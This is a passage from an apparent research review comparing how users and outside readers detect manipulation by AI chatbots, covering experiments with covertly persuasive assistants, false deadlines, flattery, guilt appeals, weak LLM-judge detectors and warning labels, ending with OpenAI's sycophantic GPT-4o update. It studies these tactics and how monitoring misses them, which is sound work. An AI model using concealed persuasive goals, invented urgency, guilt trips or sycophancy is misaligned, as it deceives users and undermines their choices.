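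People seem to notice promotion when it is out of place. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a user study of manipulative chatbot designs, a chatbot recommended specific Amazon products for better sleep without being asked, and participants overwhelmingly recognised this as advertising. They also reacted immediately when a chatbot posed as a licensed counselor and supplied a license number. A bookseller's chatbot is supposed to recommend books, so enthusiasm about one of them doesn't stand out in the same way. Ruth's assistant is somewhere in between, since advising on study plans is part of its job but she was the one who brought up the annual price.

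Outside readers of the shopping chats would have had more evidence of steering than the shoppers, though the researchers didn't test whether readers could spot it. Under open persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of other books. In the concealed version, the chatbot had instructions to keep descriptions similar in length, but the gap was still 29 words. A reader could find this gap by counting words, which a shopper has no reason to do. But a good bookseller also says more about the book that suits the customer best. To tell honest enthusiasm from steering, a reader would need the list of sponsored books, or enough transcripts to compare how the chatbot described the same book when it was sponsored and when it wasn't.

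### Deadlines that neither side can check

This problem is worse with false deadlines because, as with Ruth's midnight price, they may be worded exactly like true ones. Ruth can report that the line made her hurry, but true deadlines make people hurry too. If false deadlines are worded the same as true ones, even an expert reader has a d′ of 0 for telling them apart, and recruiting more readers or participants won't raise it.

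There is very little direct evidence on how participants and outside readers compare in judging false deadlines, and none of the experiments described so far had both groups judge the same one. The trial by Sabour and colleagues included urgency among its tactics, and the Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues has it as one of eight labelled tactics. But in the Sabour trial, the agent given the list of tactics seldom used urgency, which made up 3.0% of its replies in the financial dilemmas and 0.3% in the emotional ones. At the average conversation length, that is about 37 replies across 114 financial conversations and 4 across 123 emotional ones. At least two thirds of the financial conversations therefore contained no urgency, so we can't tell from these results how a false deadline affects people or how often they notice one.

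The agent relied much more on pleasant tactics. Charm and what the researchers call pleasure induction, such as telling people how happy an option would make them, made up 43.5% of its replies in the financial dilemmas and 61.1% in the emotional ones. Guilt trips made up 2.4% and 5.1%. A reader checking only for guilt and urgency would have flagged about one reply in twenty, though the agent led people to harmful choices in half of all conversations. Its pleasantness may also help explain why so many people called it helpful.

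In the fitness tracker dilemma, the option that the agents were secretly promoting had no reviews and was described as a "limited pre-order offer", with a 40% discount for early buyers. An agent that mentioned the discount would have been accurately repeating the product description. But the list of tactics gives this example of urgency: "This deal ends today, and it usually sells fast." Nothing in the product description supports either claim. A reader with only the chat couldn't tell the accurate version from the invented one, but a reader with the product description could do so in seconds. The participants had seen the description before the chat, so they were better equipped than most people who ask a chatbot what to buy.

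A separate label is useful for claims that nobody can check. To code the chatbot's sales talk, Salvi and colleagues gave coders each book's catalog entry and distinguished claims that the entry contradicted, such as an inflated rating, from plausible claims that it neither confirmed nor contradicted. Under open persuasion, contradicted claims were 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books, while uncheckable claims were 43 points more common. If chatbots treat deadlines similarly, a reader who marks a deadline as false only when a document contradicts it will miss most of the doubtful ones.

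*Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019) tested for false deadlines on shopping websites without relying on readers or shoppers to notice them. The study audited about 11,000 sites for dark patterns, which are designs that push or trick users into choices they might not otherwise make. It found 1,818 examples of various kinds on 1,254 sites, about 11% of the total, which the researchers regard as a lower bound. To find out which changing messages, such as countdown timers, were deceptive, their software returned to the sites every four hours for five days, or about 30 times. These repeat visits could show that a timer had reached zero and restarted with the same discount still on offer, which even a careful reader could not have learned from the first visit.

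An evaluator can check a deadline by returning later only if the claim says when the offer ends. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of how dark patterns affect AI agents that browse the web, distinguishes timers that often run out while the offer is still valid from "limited time" messages that give no deadline. If the assistant had told Ruth that the annual price was available "for a limited time", an evaluator who found the same price a month later would have good reason to suspect the claim but couldn't prove it false. One of the defenses in *DECEPTICON* is a prompt that tells the agent to pick any other item when it meets either pattern. The agent then doesn't need to check the claim, but it also passes up genuine sales. Similarly, readers who flag every deadline avoid having to check, but they also flag the real ones.

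A chatbot's deadline is harder to audit than a timer, because there may be no page to reload. The assistant could give Ruth a midnight deadline and the next customer a Friday one. An evaluator would have to ask about the annual plan again in new conversations after midnight, and compare the answers that different customers got on the same evening. The evaluator would also need to check the assistant's instructions. If the assistant made up the deadline, the instructions will not mention it. If the company made it up and put it in the instructions, the assistant repeated it faithfully, and the evaluator can discover that it is false only by returning after it has passed.

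Ruth could do the same check by looking at the price in the morning. But she can test the deadline only by letting it pass, so she risks paying more, which the evaluator doesn't. Suppose she wants the annual plan anyway, the assistant says it will cost $40 more after midnight, and she thinks there is a one in four chance that this is true. Waiting would then cost her $10 on average, so she might sensibly buy now even though she thinks the assistant is probably lying. The deadline can therefore affect her choice even if she doesn't believe it, and her purchase wouldn't show that she did.

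## Manipulative wording in the transcript compared with change in the person

To find out how closely an AI's wording is related to its effect on people, researchers need to label the AI's words in a conversation and measure the person before and after it. Two experiments from March 2026, one by Akbulut and colleagues and one by Shen and colleagues, did both.

### Arguing one side of a question

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investing and health supplements. The AI was Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked to a version that had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and was told to use specific manipulative tactics. Others talked to a version that had the same goal but no assigned tactics, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The remaining third didn't talk to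 an AI and instead turned over cards that argued for one side.

Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. People who started out opposed counted as changed if they crossed the midpoint. People who were neutral or already agreed counted if they moved at least half the remaining distance to 100, for example from 60 to 80. These thresholds are coarse, since an opponent who went from 49 to 51 counted as changed but one who went from 10 to 45 did not.

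The researchers also let people act on their final view. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the other studies, they could ask to consult an adviser, and either stake a bonus on their chosen investments or give up part of it for a trial of a supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants believed they were spending real money.

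### Counting the tactics

An LLM judge searched the AI's replies for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning another group, making people doubt their own perception, and making them doubt the people and institutions around them. It searched only the policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only on that subject.

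To check the judge, crowd workers, outside experts and the research team made 5,401 annotations of 499 replies. The judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples. On difficult replies, most of which an earlier version had flagged, it matched the human labels 57.3% of the time, and people accepted about 70% of its flags. It flagged very few replies from an AI whose only instruction was to help, so it seldom mistakes plain helpfulness for manipulation.

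In the policy conversations with real people, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to manipulate, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. The most common tactics were fear, maligning and guilt.

Both rates were more than twice as high in the simulated dialogues, where a language model played the participant. Akbulut and colleagues think this is because real and simulated participants behave differently. The prompts may also have contributed, since the researchers could make the AI more adversarial in simulated chats than would be ethical with people. An evaluator who reads only simulated transcripts could badly overestimate how often users will meet these tactics.

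### Three times the tactics, little extra change

On policy, the two versions of the AI did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. The table combines the two kinds of belief change and is calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | AI with goal and tactics | AI with goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 53.0% | 51.1% | 39.9% |
| Investing | 56.1% | 50.7% | 24.6% |
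| Health supplements | 57.0% | 45.8% | 52.2% |

An AI given only a goal changed the policy views of about 11 percentage points more people than the cards did. Also telling the AI to use tactics added about 2 points. Donations followed the same pattern, at 14.7% with tactics, 14.6% without and 12.1% with the cards.

This doesn't show that tactics have no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the extra 2 points runs from about −2 to +6. The goal-only AI also used some tactics, which makes the comparison less sharp than it looks. In a conversation with n replies, each with probability p of containing a tactic, the chance of meeting at least one is

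1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

if tactics are spread independently across replies. For five replies, the minimum in these studies, that gives 37% of conversations with the goal-only AI and 84% of conversations with the other. So the experiment compared people who mostly met a tactic with people who often did. If one tactic was enough to have an effect, it could have changed the minds of up to about 12% of the people who met one, and the results would look much the same. Tactics probably cluster in some conversations, so this is only a rough guide.

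The results on the other subjects are stronger evidence that the instructions mattered. The AI with tactics was significantly better at strengthening existing views on investing, and at both strengthening and reversing preferences about supplements. It also did at least slightly better than the goal-only AI on all twelve outcomes across the three subjects. These outcomes aren't independent, because the same people contributed to several of them, but their consistent direction suggests a small real effect.

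The researchers counted tactics only on policy, where the instructions made the least difference to beliefs, so we don't know how many the AI used on supplements, where the instructions made the most difference. The goal-only AI was also told not to deceive, so some of the other version's advantage could come from invented facts, which are not among the eight tactics. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of tactics is "not consistently predictive" of success. That is a fair summary, though frequency may still predict success in some cases.

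### Which tactics went with more change

Akbulut and colleagues also found that, in the policy conversations, people tended to change less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt and more when it maligned others or sowed doubt. If the tactics caused these differences, an evaluator who treated guilt appeals as the most dangerous tactic would be focusing on the wrong one.

However, the researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests they ran. Testing five tactics against four outcomes, for example, would produce one statistically significant result by chance on average. They also left out any tactic with 150 cases or fewer. The patterns they describe don't involve false urgency, such as an invented deadline, which a shopping assistant has far more reason to use than an AI arguing about farm subsidies.

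A bigger problem is that the participant's resistance may cause the tactic, as when an AI tries guilt or fear because gentler arguments have failed. The topic could also affect both which tactics the AI uses and how much people change their minds. It is easy to make frightening arguments about whether police should use facial recognition, and to attack the other side over whether to fund public broadcasters. If people's views on broadcasting were easier to change, those attacks would look effective even if they did nothing.

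*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) has the same difficulty with a different set of labels. Across experiments with human and AI persuaders, flattery and misleading statements predicted success even after the researchers accounted for the other labels. The odds of success were 1.83 times as high with flattery, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. But the researchers point out that a persuader might flatter someone because that person has just agreed. To tell whether the flattery led to the agreement or followed from it, an evaluator would need to know which came first, or assign flattery at random.

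Flattery wasn't one of the eight tactics in the Google DeepMind study, but it was available to the manipulative agent built by Sabour and colleagues, which relied far more on pleasantness than on guilt or urgency. A checklist made up mostly of threats and pressure could therefore miss much of what persuades people, which would partly explain the apparent gap between tactics and effects. But additional labels can be hard to apply consistently and to study separately. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, misleading statements had the lowest agreement of any category (a kappa of 0.36 and an alpha of 0.44). They also hardly ever appeared without false statements, so it is hard to tell what separate effect they had.

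*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), however, found that stronger manipulative framing went with greater behavioral susceptibility. It varied features such as authority, urgency and social proof while keeping the underlying tasks comparable, which makes it less likely that differences in topic explain the results. Authority and emotional framing had the strongest effects, and some effects were still present a week later. In a free conversation, by contrast, the AI chooses when to apply pressure, so the people who receive the most may be those who were hardest to persuade.

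### Detectors and the size of a belief shift

Shen and colleagues tested whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could pick out the conversations that changed people most. Their 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. The AI had a hidden goal, either harmful or prosocial, in four of the six conditions and was a neutral assistant in the other two. It knew the participant's background and personality in two of the hidden-goal conditions and one of the neutral ones. At each turn, an AI with a hidden goal received three tactics from a list of 17 and could use one or none. Smith and colleagues later reused this list in their trial of warnings.

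Harmful goals moved people by about 10 points on the 100-point scale, whether or not the AI had personal information about them. The published averages for prosocial goals are −2.8 without personal information and −0.4 with it. The minus signs most likely mean that people moved away from the harmful statement, as the prosocial AI intended, because the overall average of 5.8 for the four hidden-goal conditions is correct only if both numbers count as positive. On that reading, harmful goals still had the larger effect, but the gap is about 8 points, not the 12 it would be if people had moved against the prosocial AI's goal.

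The researchers then had GPT-4o score every conversation using the prompts from four earlier detection frameworks. They compared its scores with the size of each participant's belief shift, ignoring direction.

| What GPT-4o scored | Correlation with size of shift |
|---|---|
| Overall persuasiveness, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| Any unethical persuasion strategy | −0.023 |
| Average of truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |
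| Lying (AI-LieDar) | 0.007 |
| Manipulation (CLAIM, built for courtroom dialogue) | 0.039 |
| Manipulation (MentalManip, built for film dialogue) | −0.022 |

Only the persuasiveness rating had a statistically significant correlation, and it accounts for just about 2% of the variation. Shen and colleagues conclude that detecting manipulative language and predicting belief change are different tasks, and that the detectors may still be good at the first.

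The results can't show whether the detectors were good, because even a perfect detector would have had almost no correlation with the size of people's belief shifts. Individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, with or without a hidden goal. The average shift towards the AI's goal was 5.8 points in the hidden-goal conditions, compared with 1.4 with the neutral assistant. If shifts follow a bell curve, their average size, ignoring direction, would be about 18.2 points with a hidden goal and 17.6 without. A detector that identified every hidden goal with no false alarms would then have a correlation of only about 0.02. One that identified every *harmful* goal would reach about 0.06, which is barely distinguishable from zero in a sample of this size.

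Ignoring direction discards most of the useful information, because someone who moved 20 points away from the AI's goal counts the same as someone who moved 20 points towards it. With signed shifts, a perfect detector of harmful goals could have reached roughly 0.2. That is still low, because people's ratings vary for many reasons unrelated to manipulation, but it would make a good detector easier to tell from a poor one.

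Simulations can produce much stronger correlations. In *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark in which the user also appears to be a language model, the correlation between how manipulative an AI was and its impact on the user had a magnitude of about 0.89. It was calculated from 65 averages, each combining one model's scores across a category of scenarios. Averaging removes most of the variation between conversations, as it did when readers and users seemed to agree almost perfectly about whole chatbots but not about single dialogues. A simulated user may also react to manipulative wording more predictably than a person does. The result therefore doesn't contradict the weak correlations in real conversations or show that a transcript score can identify which real users changed their minds.

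### Predicting the change directly

Shen and colleagues had more success when they gave four language models the conversation, the statement and the participant's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final rating. The predicted shifts correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. The researchers take this as evidence that the conversation contains meaningful information about how far someone's belief will move.

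It may contain less than these figures suggest, because the initial rating is informative by itself. Someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up, and someone who placed the slider unusually high or low will tend to land nearer the average the second time. Suppose the ratings before and after have the same spread and a correlation of ρ with each other. A rule that never sees the conversation, and simply predicts that everyone will move part of the way towards the average, will then produce predictions whose correlation with the actual shifts is

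r = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

If ρ is 0.7, which would not be unusual for opinions rated on a slider, r is about 0.39. That matches the weakest of the four models and is not far below the best. Shen and colleagues did not compare the models with a rule like this, so we can't tell how much the transcripts improved the predictions. They also measured the models against signed shifts and the detectors against the size of shifts, so 0.46 and 0.137 are not directly comparable.

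The models' errors were also large, typically between 20 and 22 points (root mean square). Someone who predicted the average shift of 3.3 points for every participant would have had an error of about 22.4 points. The best model, GPT-4o, improved on that constant guess by about a tenth. It predicted too little change on average, while Gemini and Llama predicted too much, contrary to the remark in the paper's conclusion that models underestimate the shifts.

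Adding the participant's age, job, personality scores and other background information made no consistent difference. This is a little surprising, since missing context is one of the main reasons to doubt outside readers' judgments. But a personality score is a poor substitute for what a participant like Ruth knows, such as that she failed the exam.

Both experiments used LLM judges to compare wording with effects, so they are only indirect evidence about human readers. Human readers might recognize that someone who writes "I suppose so" has given in rather than agreed. They might also be less consistent than the models, as they were when predicting what users thought of a chatbot. But the variation in people's belief shifts would limit human readers as much as it limits the models. Even a reader who correctly identified every harmful goal would often be wrong about which participants it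 had affected.

### Tactics without change, and change without tactics

Both measurements are useful despite the weak link between tactics and effects, because they answer different questions. Akbulut and colleagues regard a manipulative attempt as a harm in itself, which evaluators should record whether or not it succeeds. A guilt appeal that fails on one customer may work on the next.

The law sometimes makes the same distinction. Akbulut and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act bans manipulative practices only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Washington's law on companion chatbots instead requires operators to take measures against particular techniques aimed at minors. A company could test for those techniques largely by reading transcripts, but it would also need evidence about what happens to users to show that its chatbot complies with the European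 rule.

People can also change their minds for good reasons. *Just the Facts* (2026) studies conversations in which an AI reduces someone's belief in a conspiracy theory by answering their reasons for it with evidence. An evaluator who treated a large belief shift as a sign of manipulation would penalize this AI for persuading people with evidence. Facts may also account for much of the change in other experiments. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier research in which the amount of factual information in an AI's replies was one of the main reasons they were persuasive. If most of the change comes from information, counting guilt trips in the transcript will not predict it well.

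A shift towards the AI's goal also doesn't necessarily harm the person. In the investing studies, the AI promoted a steady fund to some people and a risky one to others, and nobody could say which was right for a particular participant. The measure shows that the AI influenced people, but someone still has to judge whether that influence was good for them.

A change in someone's belief rating can misrepresent what they believe. *Just the Facts* considers whether explaining a belief makes people notice gaps in their understanding, in which case the baseline may depend on whether they rate the belief before or after explaining it. Someone may also lower their rating of a conspiracy theory because one of their reasons turned out to be wrong, but remain convinced of the theory. The study includes a control group that talks with the AI about something unrelated, such as whether cats are better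 than dogs, to see how much beliefs would have changed anyway. An evaluator of a shopping assistant could use a similar control group of customers who talk to it about delivery times.

### What participants said about the AI

Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate the AI from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. They did not ask participants whether it had manipulated them. Three of the ratings come closest to that question.

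| Subject and AI | Helpful | Balanced and objective | Main priority was helping me decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, goal only | 4.25 | 3.70 | 3.64 |
| Policy, goal and tactics | 4.24 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Investing, goal only | 3.90 | 3.56 | 3.80 |
| Investing, goal and tactics | 4.06 | 3.47 | 3.82 |
| Health, goal only | 2.71 | 2.48 | 2.73 |
| Health, goal and tactics | 3.16 | 2.64 | 2.99 |

Both versions of the AI had instructions to argue for one side. On policy and investing, participants still leaned towards agreeing that the AI was balanced and that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves, so many of them evidently did not recognize its goal.

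In the policy conversations, the helpfulness rating stayed the same when the rate of manipulative tactics more than tripled, while the balance rating fell by 0.2 points. With about 1,200 people in each group, a drop that size is unlikely to be chance, so participants seem to have noticed something. But an evaluator who saw only an average of 3.50 would have little reason to suspect that nearly a third of the AI's replies contained a manipulative tactic.

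On health, people rated the AI instructed to manipulate as more helpful and more balanced than the goal-only version, and it also changed more of their preferences. One possible reason is that participants found the goal-only version more repetitive and less knowledgeable. The researchers suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made this version stick closely to the information it had. A company choosing between these two versions by user ratings would have picked the one instructed to manipulate.

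Before revealing the hidden goal, Shen and colleagues asked participants to rate how manipulative the AI had been and to say whether it had been pushing them towards a harmful or a beneficial decision. Participants answered after giving their final belief rating, so the questions couldn't have affected the measured shift. But the paper reports no results for the manipulation question. Those answers would show whether people who felt manipulated changed their beliefs less, and how often people suspected a neutral assistant of manipulation. Researchers could also have outside readers rate the same transcripts, then compare both sets of judgments with the AI's hidden goal and the participant's belief shift in each conversation.

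The wording of the question would complicate that comparison, because "manipulative" was defined as the AI having a hidden incentive and trying to push the participant towards it. A participant who felt guilty about refusing, but thought the AI's aim was obvious, might reasonably have given the AI a low score for manipulation, even though an outside reader working from a list of tactics would have flagged the appeal to guilt.

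## Participants who are warned, and participants who reread their own chats

An outside reader often has information that the participant lacks, such as a list of tactics, the AI's hidden goal, or other people's chats. Several experiments gave participants some of this information and measured how their judgments or beliefs changed. If Ruth learns about the company's instructions and then judges her conversation just as a reader would, she and the reader had disagreed because they knew different things. If she still judges it differently, taking part probably itself affected her judgment.

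### Labels during the conversation

Smith and colleagues tested their labelling interface on 488 Americans, who each asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. People who asked about managing money, for example, got an AI that steered them towards risky decisions. After the AI's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. A tag then marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic, including the earlier ones. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might influence the reader and what hidden motive it might serve. The other 250 people talked to the same AI without labels.

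Participants without labels moved 15.3 points towards the AI's goal on a 100-point scale, and those with labels moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 8 to 16 points, so the labels may have prevented between half of the shift and all of it. Some of the remaining 3.3 points may be regression to the mean, because the software offered people topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise the second time.

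The researchers had the AI choose a tactic and a motive before writing each reply, and these labels showed those choices, so they were better than any an outside reader could have supplied. The trial therefore shows how nearly perfect information affects participants. A detector that made mistakes might protect people less, or lead them to reject good advice. Nobody in the trial talked to an honest AI, so we can't tell whether the labels made people better at recognizing manipulation or just more suspicious.

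The AI also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. If the labels led people to push back, they would have met less manipulation than the unlabelled group, which could account for part of the 78%.

In the interviews before the trial, the labels seem to have helped people name something they had already sensed. The participant who felt pushed "but I didn't know how" said the labels made it more apparent, and several others said the labels matched their own impressions.

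### Judging the same advice after a debriefing

Participants who saw no labels mostly trusted the AI. On scales from 1 to 7, they gave it average ratings of 5.0 for good intentions, 4.8 for reliability and 4.6 for being ethical, compared with 3.5, 3.2 and 2.8 from participants who saw labels. Yet when asked whether the advice had pushed them towards one conclusion, the group without labels averaged 4.3, just above the midpoint, so some of them must have noticed a push.

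The researchers then told everyone that they had instructed the AI to manipulate, revealed its hidden goal, and repeated the questions about its advice.

| Rating of the advice (1 to 7) | Unlabelled, before debriefing | Unlabelled, after | Labelled, before debriefing | Labelled, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.91 | 3.93 | 3.76 | 3.15 |
| Well-rounded | 4.54 | 3.66 | 3.20 | 2.73 |
| Biased | 4.30 | 5.28 | 5.55 | 5.85 |
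| Helpful | 4.74 | 4.09 | 3.70 | 3.29 |
| Plan to act on it | 4.24 | 3.63 | 3.23 | 2.81 |

After the debriefing, the unlabelled participants' ratings moved 60% to 85% of the way to those the labelled participants had given beforehand. So most of the difference between the two groups' ratings came from information that people could still use after the conversation. The researchers didn't measure beliefs again after the debriefing, so we don't know whether the 15-point shift would also have shrunk, since a person can decide that the advice was biased and still hold the opinion they formed from it.

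Participants who saw the labels also lowered their ratings of the advice further after the debriefing, even though they had already seen the tactics and motives. They may have treated the labels as guesses until the researchers confirmed them. They may also have thought that the researchers now expected a lower score.

### What people type when they have been warned

A transcript reader might try to judge from a participant's replies whether the participant noticed the manipulation. Smith and colleagues coded all 1,927 messages that labelled participants sent. Three coders reached an alpha of 0.82 on a sample of 20 conversations, much higher than the agreement on the AI's tactics. Practising on 30 other conversations first may have helped, but users' replies may also be easier to classify.

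About 40% of the messages showed no resistance, and 28% argued with the content of the advice. Only 4.6% challenged the AI's motives, for example by asking, "are you trying to manipulate me". Participants sent some messages before the labels appeared, but even if every challenge came afterwards, challenges would make up only about 7% of the messages written with the labels in view. Someone reading the transcript will therefore often be wrong to assume that a participant who didn't object noticed nothing.

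People who resisted less tended to move further towards the AI's goal, with a correlation of 0.28. The correlation doesn't show that arguing back protected anyone, because people who found the advice convincing had less reason to argue.

### Stating the aim before the conversation starts

Labels on individual messages combine several kinds of information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated two of them by comparing a notice that the chatbot was an AI with one that also stated its aim. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, without revealing that goal.

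One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card, and then a banner throughout the chat, saying that the messages were AI-generated. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion without telling them, named the position the chatbot would argue for, and quoted the instructions.

| Notice | People | Shift towards the policy (0 to 100) | "Tried to manipulate me" (1 to 7) | "I feel deceived" (1 to 7) |
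|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| AI label | 494 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| AI label and persuasive intent | 497 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The manipulation scores are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, probably because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot (at least 98% in every group). Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI, but such a notice would do little for someone like Ruth, who already knows that the assistant is software.

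The statement of intent roughly halved the shift. At the end of the survey, 79.1% of the people who had seen it remembered it, and 1.4% of the AI-label group wrongly remembered seeing one. If it worked only on people who remembered it, its effect on them was

6.66 / (0.791 − 0.014) ≈ 8.6 points

where 6.66 is the researchers' estimate, from an exploratory analysis, of how much the statement of intent reduced persuasion compared with the AI label alone. The assumption about memory is doubtful, because a warning might make someone more critical during the chat and slip their mind by the end.

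People who saw no notice leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot had tried to persuade them (about 4.6 out of 7 on a set of three questions), but most rejected the word "manipulate". Even those who had read the chatbot's instructions averaged only 3.2 on the question about manipulation. They may have thought that a campaign is entitled to argue its case with evidence. An outside reader who counts any concealed aim as manipulation would judge the same facts differently, and more information wouldn't settle the disagreement because it is about the definition.

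A warning can also make people reject good arguments, just as the imagined customers in Main's scenarios overcorrected for flattery, so we can't assume that the half of the effect that disappeared was manipulation and the half that remained was honest persuasion. The experiment can't show how much of the drop was overcorrection because it didn't include a chatbot with no side to argue.

Participants who knew the aim also said they argued more with the chatbot in their heads, but few showed it in writing. A search for phrases such as "I disagree" and "not convinced" found at least one in the messages of 15.5% of this group, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. Someone reading the transcripts would see little sign of most of this extra resistance.

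### Warnings that made little difference

Salvi and colleagues gave some of their book shoppers a warning and "Sponsored" labels, which roughly doubled the combined detection score, from 17.9% to 35.1%. But 55.5% of these shoppers still chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who got the same sales talk without a warning. That difference could be due to chance, although the figures are also compatible with a reduction of up to about 12 points. Perhaps shoppers who knew about the promotion didn't mind it, since a sponsored book can still be good.

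beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?* summarizes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favored one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, and most were unaware of the bias. Here too, warnings didn't reduce the effect, whether participants received them before or after using the assistant.

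These experiments also provide some evidence that taking part itself makes people easier to influence. The suggestions influenced people more when they appeared during writing than when people read similar suggestions as static text. A transcript reader may therefore underestimate how strongly a message affected the participant, because the same words affect the reader less. But autocomplete is a special case, since people who accept a suggestion make it part of their own writing, whereas Ruth doesn't have to write any of the assistant's sales pitch herself.

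Across these experiments, more specific warnings seem to work better. A notice that the chatbot was an AI did not reduce its influence, a statement of its aim and instructions halved it, and labels on individual messages removed most of it. But the experiments used different AIs, topics and measures, and only Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared two kinds of notice directly. In addition, the AI whose messages were labelled was giving harmful advice, which people may find easier to reject once they become suspicious.

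### Going back over a month of chats

Participants can also see a conversation as a reader would by rereading it afterward. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults talked to a companion chatbot called Day over an average of 26 days, sending about 168 messages each. Before each session, a language model read the participant's whole history and wrote a psychological profile and a list of goals for the conversation. A second model then talked with the participant. Its instructions in some weeks were to dig deeper into whatever the person mentioned, and in others to act bored and change the subject. Participants knew that Day was an AI, but not that it had profiles, goals or strategies.

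In the interview afterwards, each participant spent 20 minutes reviewing their own transcripts with a researcher and highlighting anything notable. Half of the participants said that Day had sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it kept asking questions. One felt "pushed" and needed time to relax. Participants were much better at noticing Day's behavior than at explaining it. Some thought Day was having an off day when it had been programmed to change strategy.

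They then spent ten minutes reading anonymized excerpts from other people's chats. According to Yun and colleagues, this often led them to notice how Day matched each person's tone and to wonder whether replies that had felt personal were programmed.

Such a comparison can reveal a script that is hard to notice from inside one conversation. Day's instructions included a sample reply for people who seemed uninterested: "C'mon, that's it? Gimme something more." One participant recalled that when they tried to drop a subject, Day replied, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now." Another remembered Day saying, "Give me some more, please." Both were struck by how unlike an AI this seemed. Someone who read all 22 sets of transcripts would have had a good chance of recognizing the formula.

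Finally, the researchers showed participants the profile, memories and goals that Day had been using for them. All 22 saw their earlier conversations differently. One said, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals," and another now thought of Day as the "mastermind" of their chats. Eleven looked more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One of them had believed that Day had learned not to press them, then realized that this version of Day never pressed anyone. Yet 16 still credited Day with adapting to them, and one compared learning all this to finding out how a vacuum cleaner works.

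Rereading their own chats helped people recognize pressure, but few seem to have worked out the system behind it before the researchers explained it. The evidence for this sequence is fairly weak, because everyone went through the stages in the same order and the researchers didn't score what people had understood after each one. They also didn't ask whether Day had manipulated anyone. Day mostly tried to draw people out, which many participants enjoyed.

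### What rereading can and cannot recover

If Ruth reread her conversation, she would see that the guilt line, the deadline and the hook all came after she tried to stop, a pattern she couldn't have seen while it was happening. She would then know nearly as much as an outside reader about what was said and in what order.

Ruth's feelings at the time are harder to recover, because the transcript doesn't record them and her memory may have changed. In the disclosure experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that 29.5% of the people who saw no notice later reported having seen an AI label. They knew they were talking to an AI and probably inferred that there had been a label. Ruth might similarly learn that the assistant was selling annual plans and then "remember" having suspected it all along, a form of hindsight bias.

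Embarrassment may also affect what people report. Yun and colleagues had asked participants to talk to Day as if they were in a coffee shop where anyone could overhear, and eight said they had consciously limited what they disclosed. One would have discussed personal problems only if privacy were guaranteed. Another participant had told Day things about her relationship that she kept from her friends. Because participants chose which passages to highlight, they could skip any they didn't want to discuss with a researcher, and those may be the ones where emotional pressure worked best. Someone who gave in to a guilt trip might also deny that it had affected them, or exaggerate the pressure to excuse a purchase they regret.

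A debriefing can also suggest an answer to participants. In the interviews by Smith and colleagues, the moderator went back to a message from before the first warning and asked participants whether they read it differently now than they had during the conversation. The question is useful because it asks people to separate their present judgment from their earlier one. But the labels were still on the screen and showed participants which messages to reconsider, so we can't tell from their answers what they would have noticed by rereading without the labels.

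The false-goal test suggested earlier for readers would also work with users. Researchers could tell some users of an honest assistant that it had a hidden goal, then count how many found signs of it. They would have to correct the false story afterwards. Neither the Day study nor the labelling trial included such a group, so some of what people identified as manipulation after a debriefing may have been harmless conversation that now looked suspicious.

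Researchers can check some reinterpretations against the AI's instructions. The participant who decided that Day had never learned to stop pressing was right, because that version had instructions to move on. But if Ruth says after a debriefing that the guilt line had made her uneasy, nobody can check this unless she recorded her unease at the time.

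## User ratings and log reviews in deployed assistants

Users of ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI can rate replies with a tap during a conversation. The companies also keep the conversations, at least for a while, so staff or language models can review them later. This gives a company both the participant's view and the outside reader's view of a real product, on a scale that few experiments can match. But the ratings show only whether someone liked a reply, not whether it put pressure on them.

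### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

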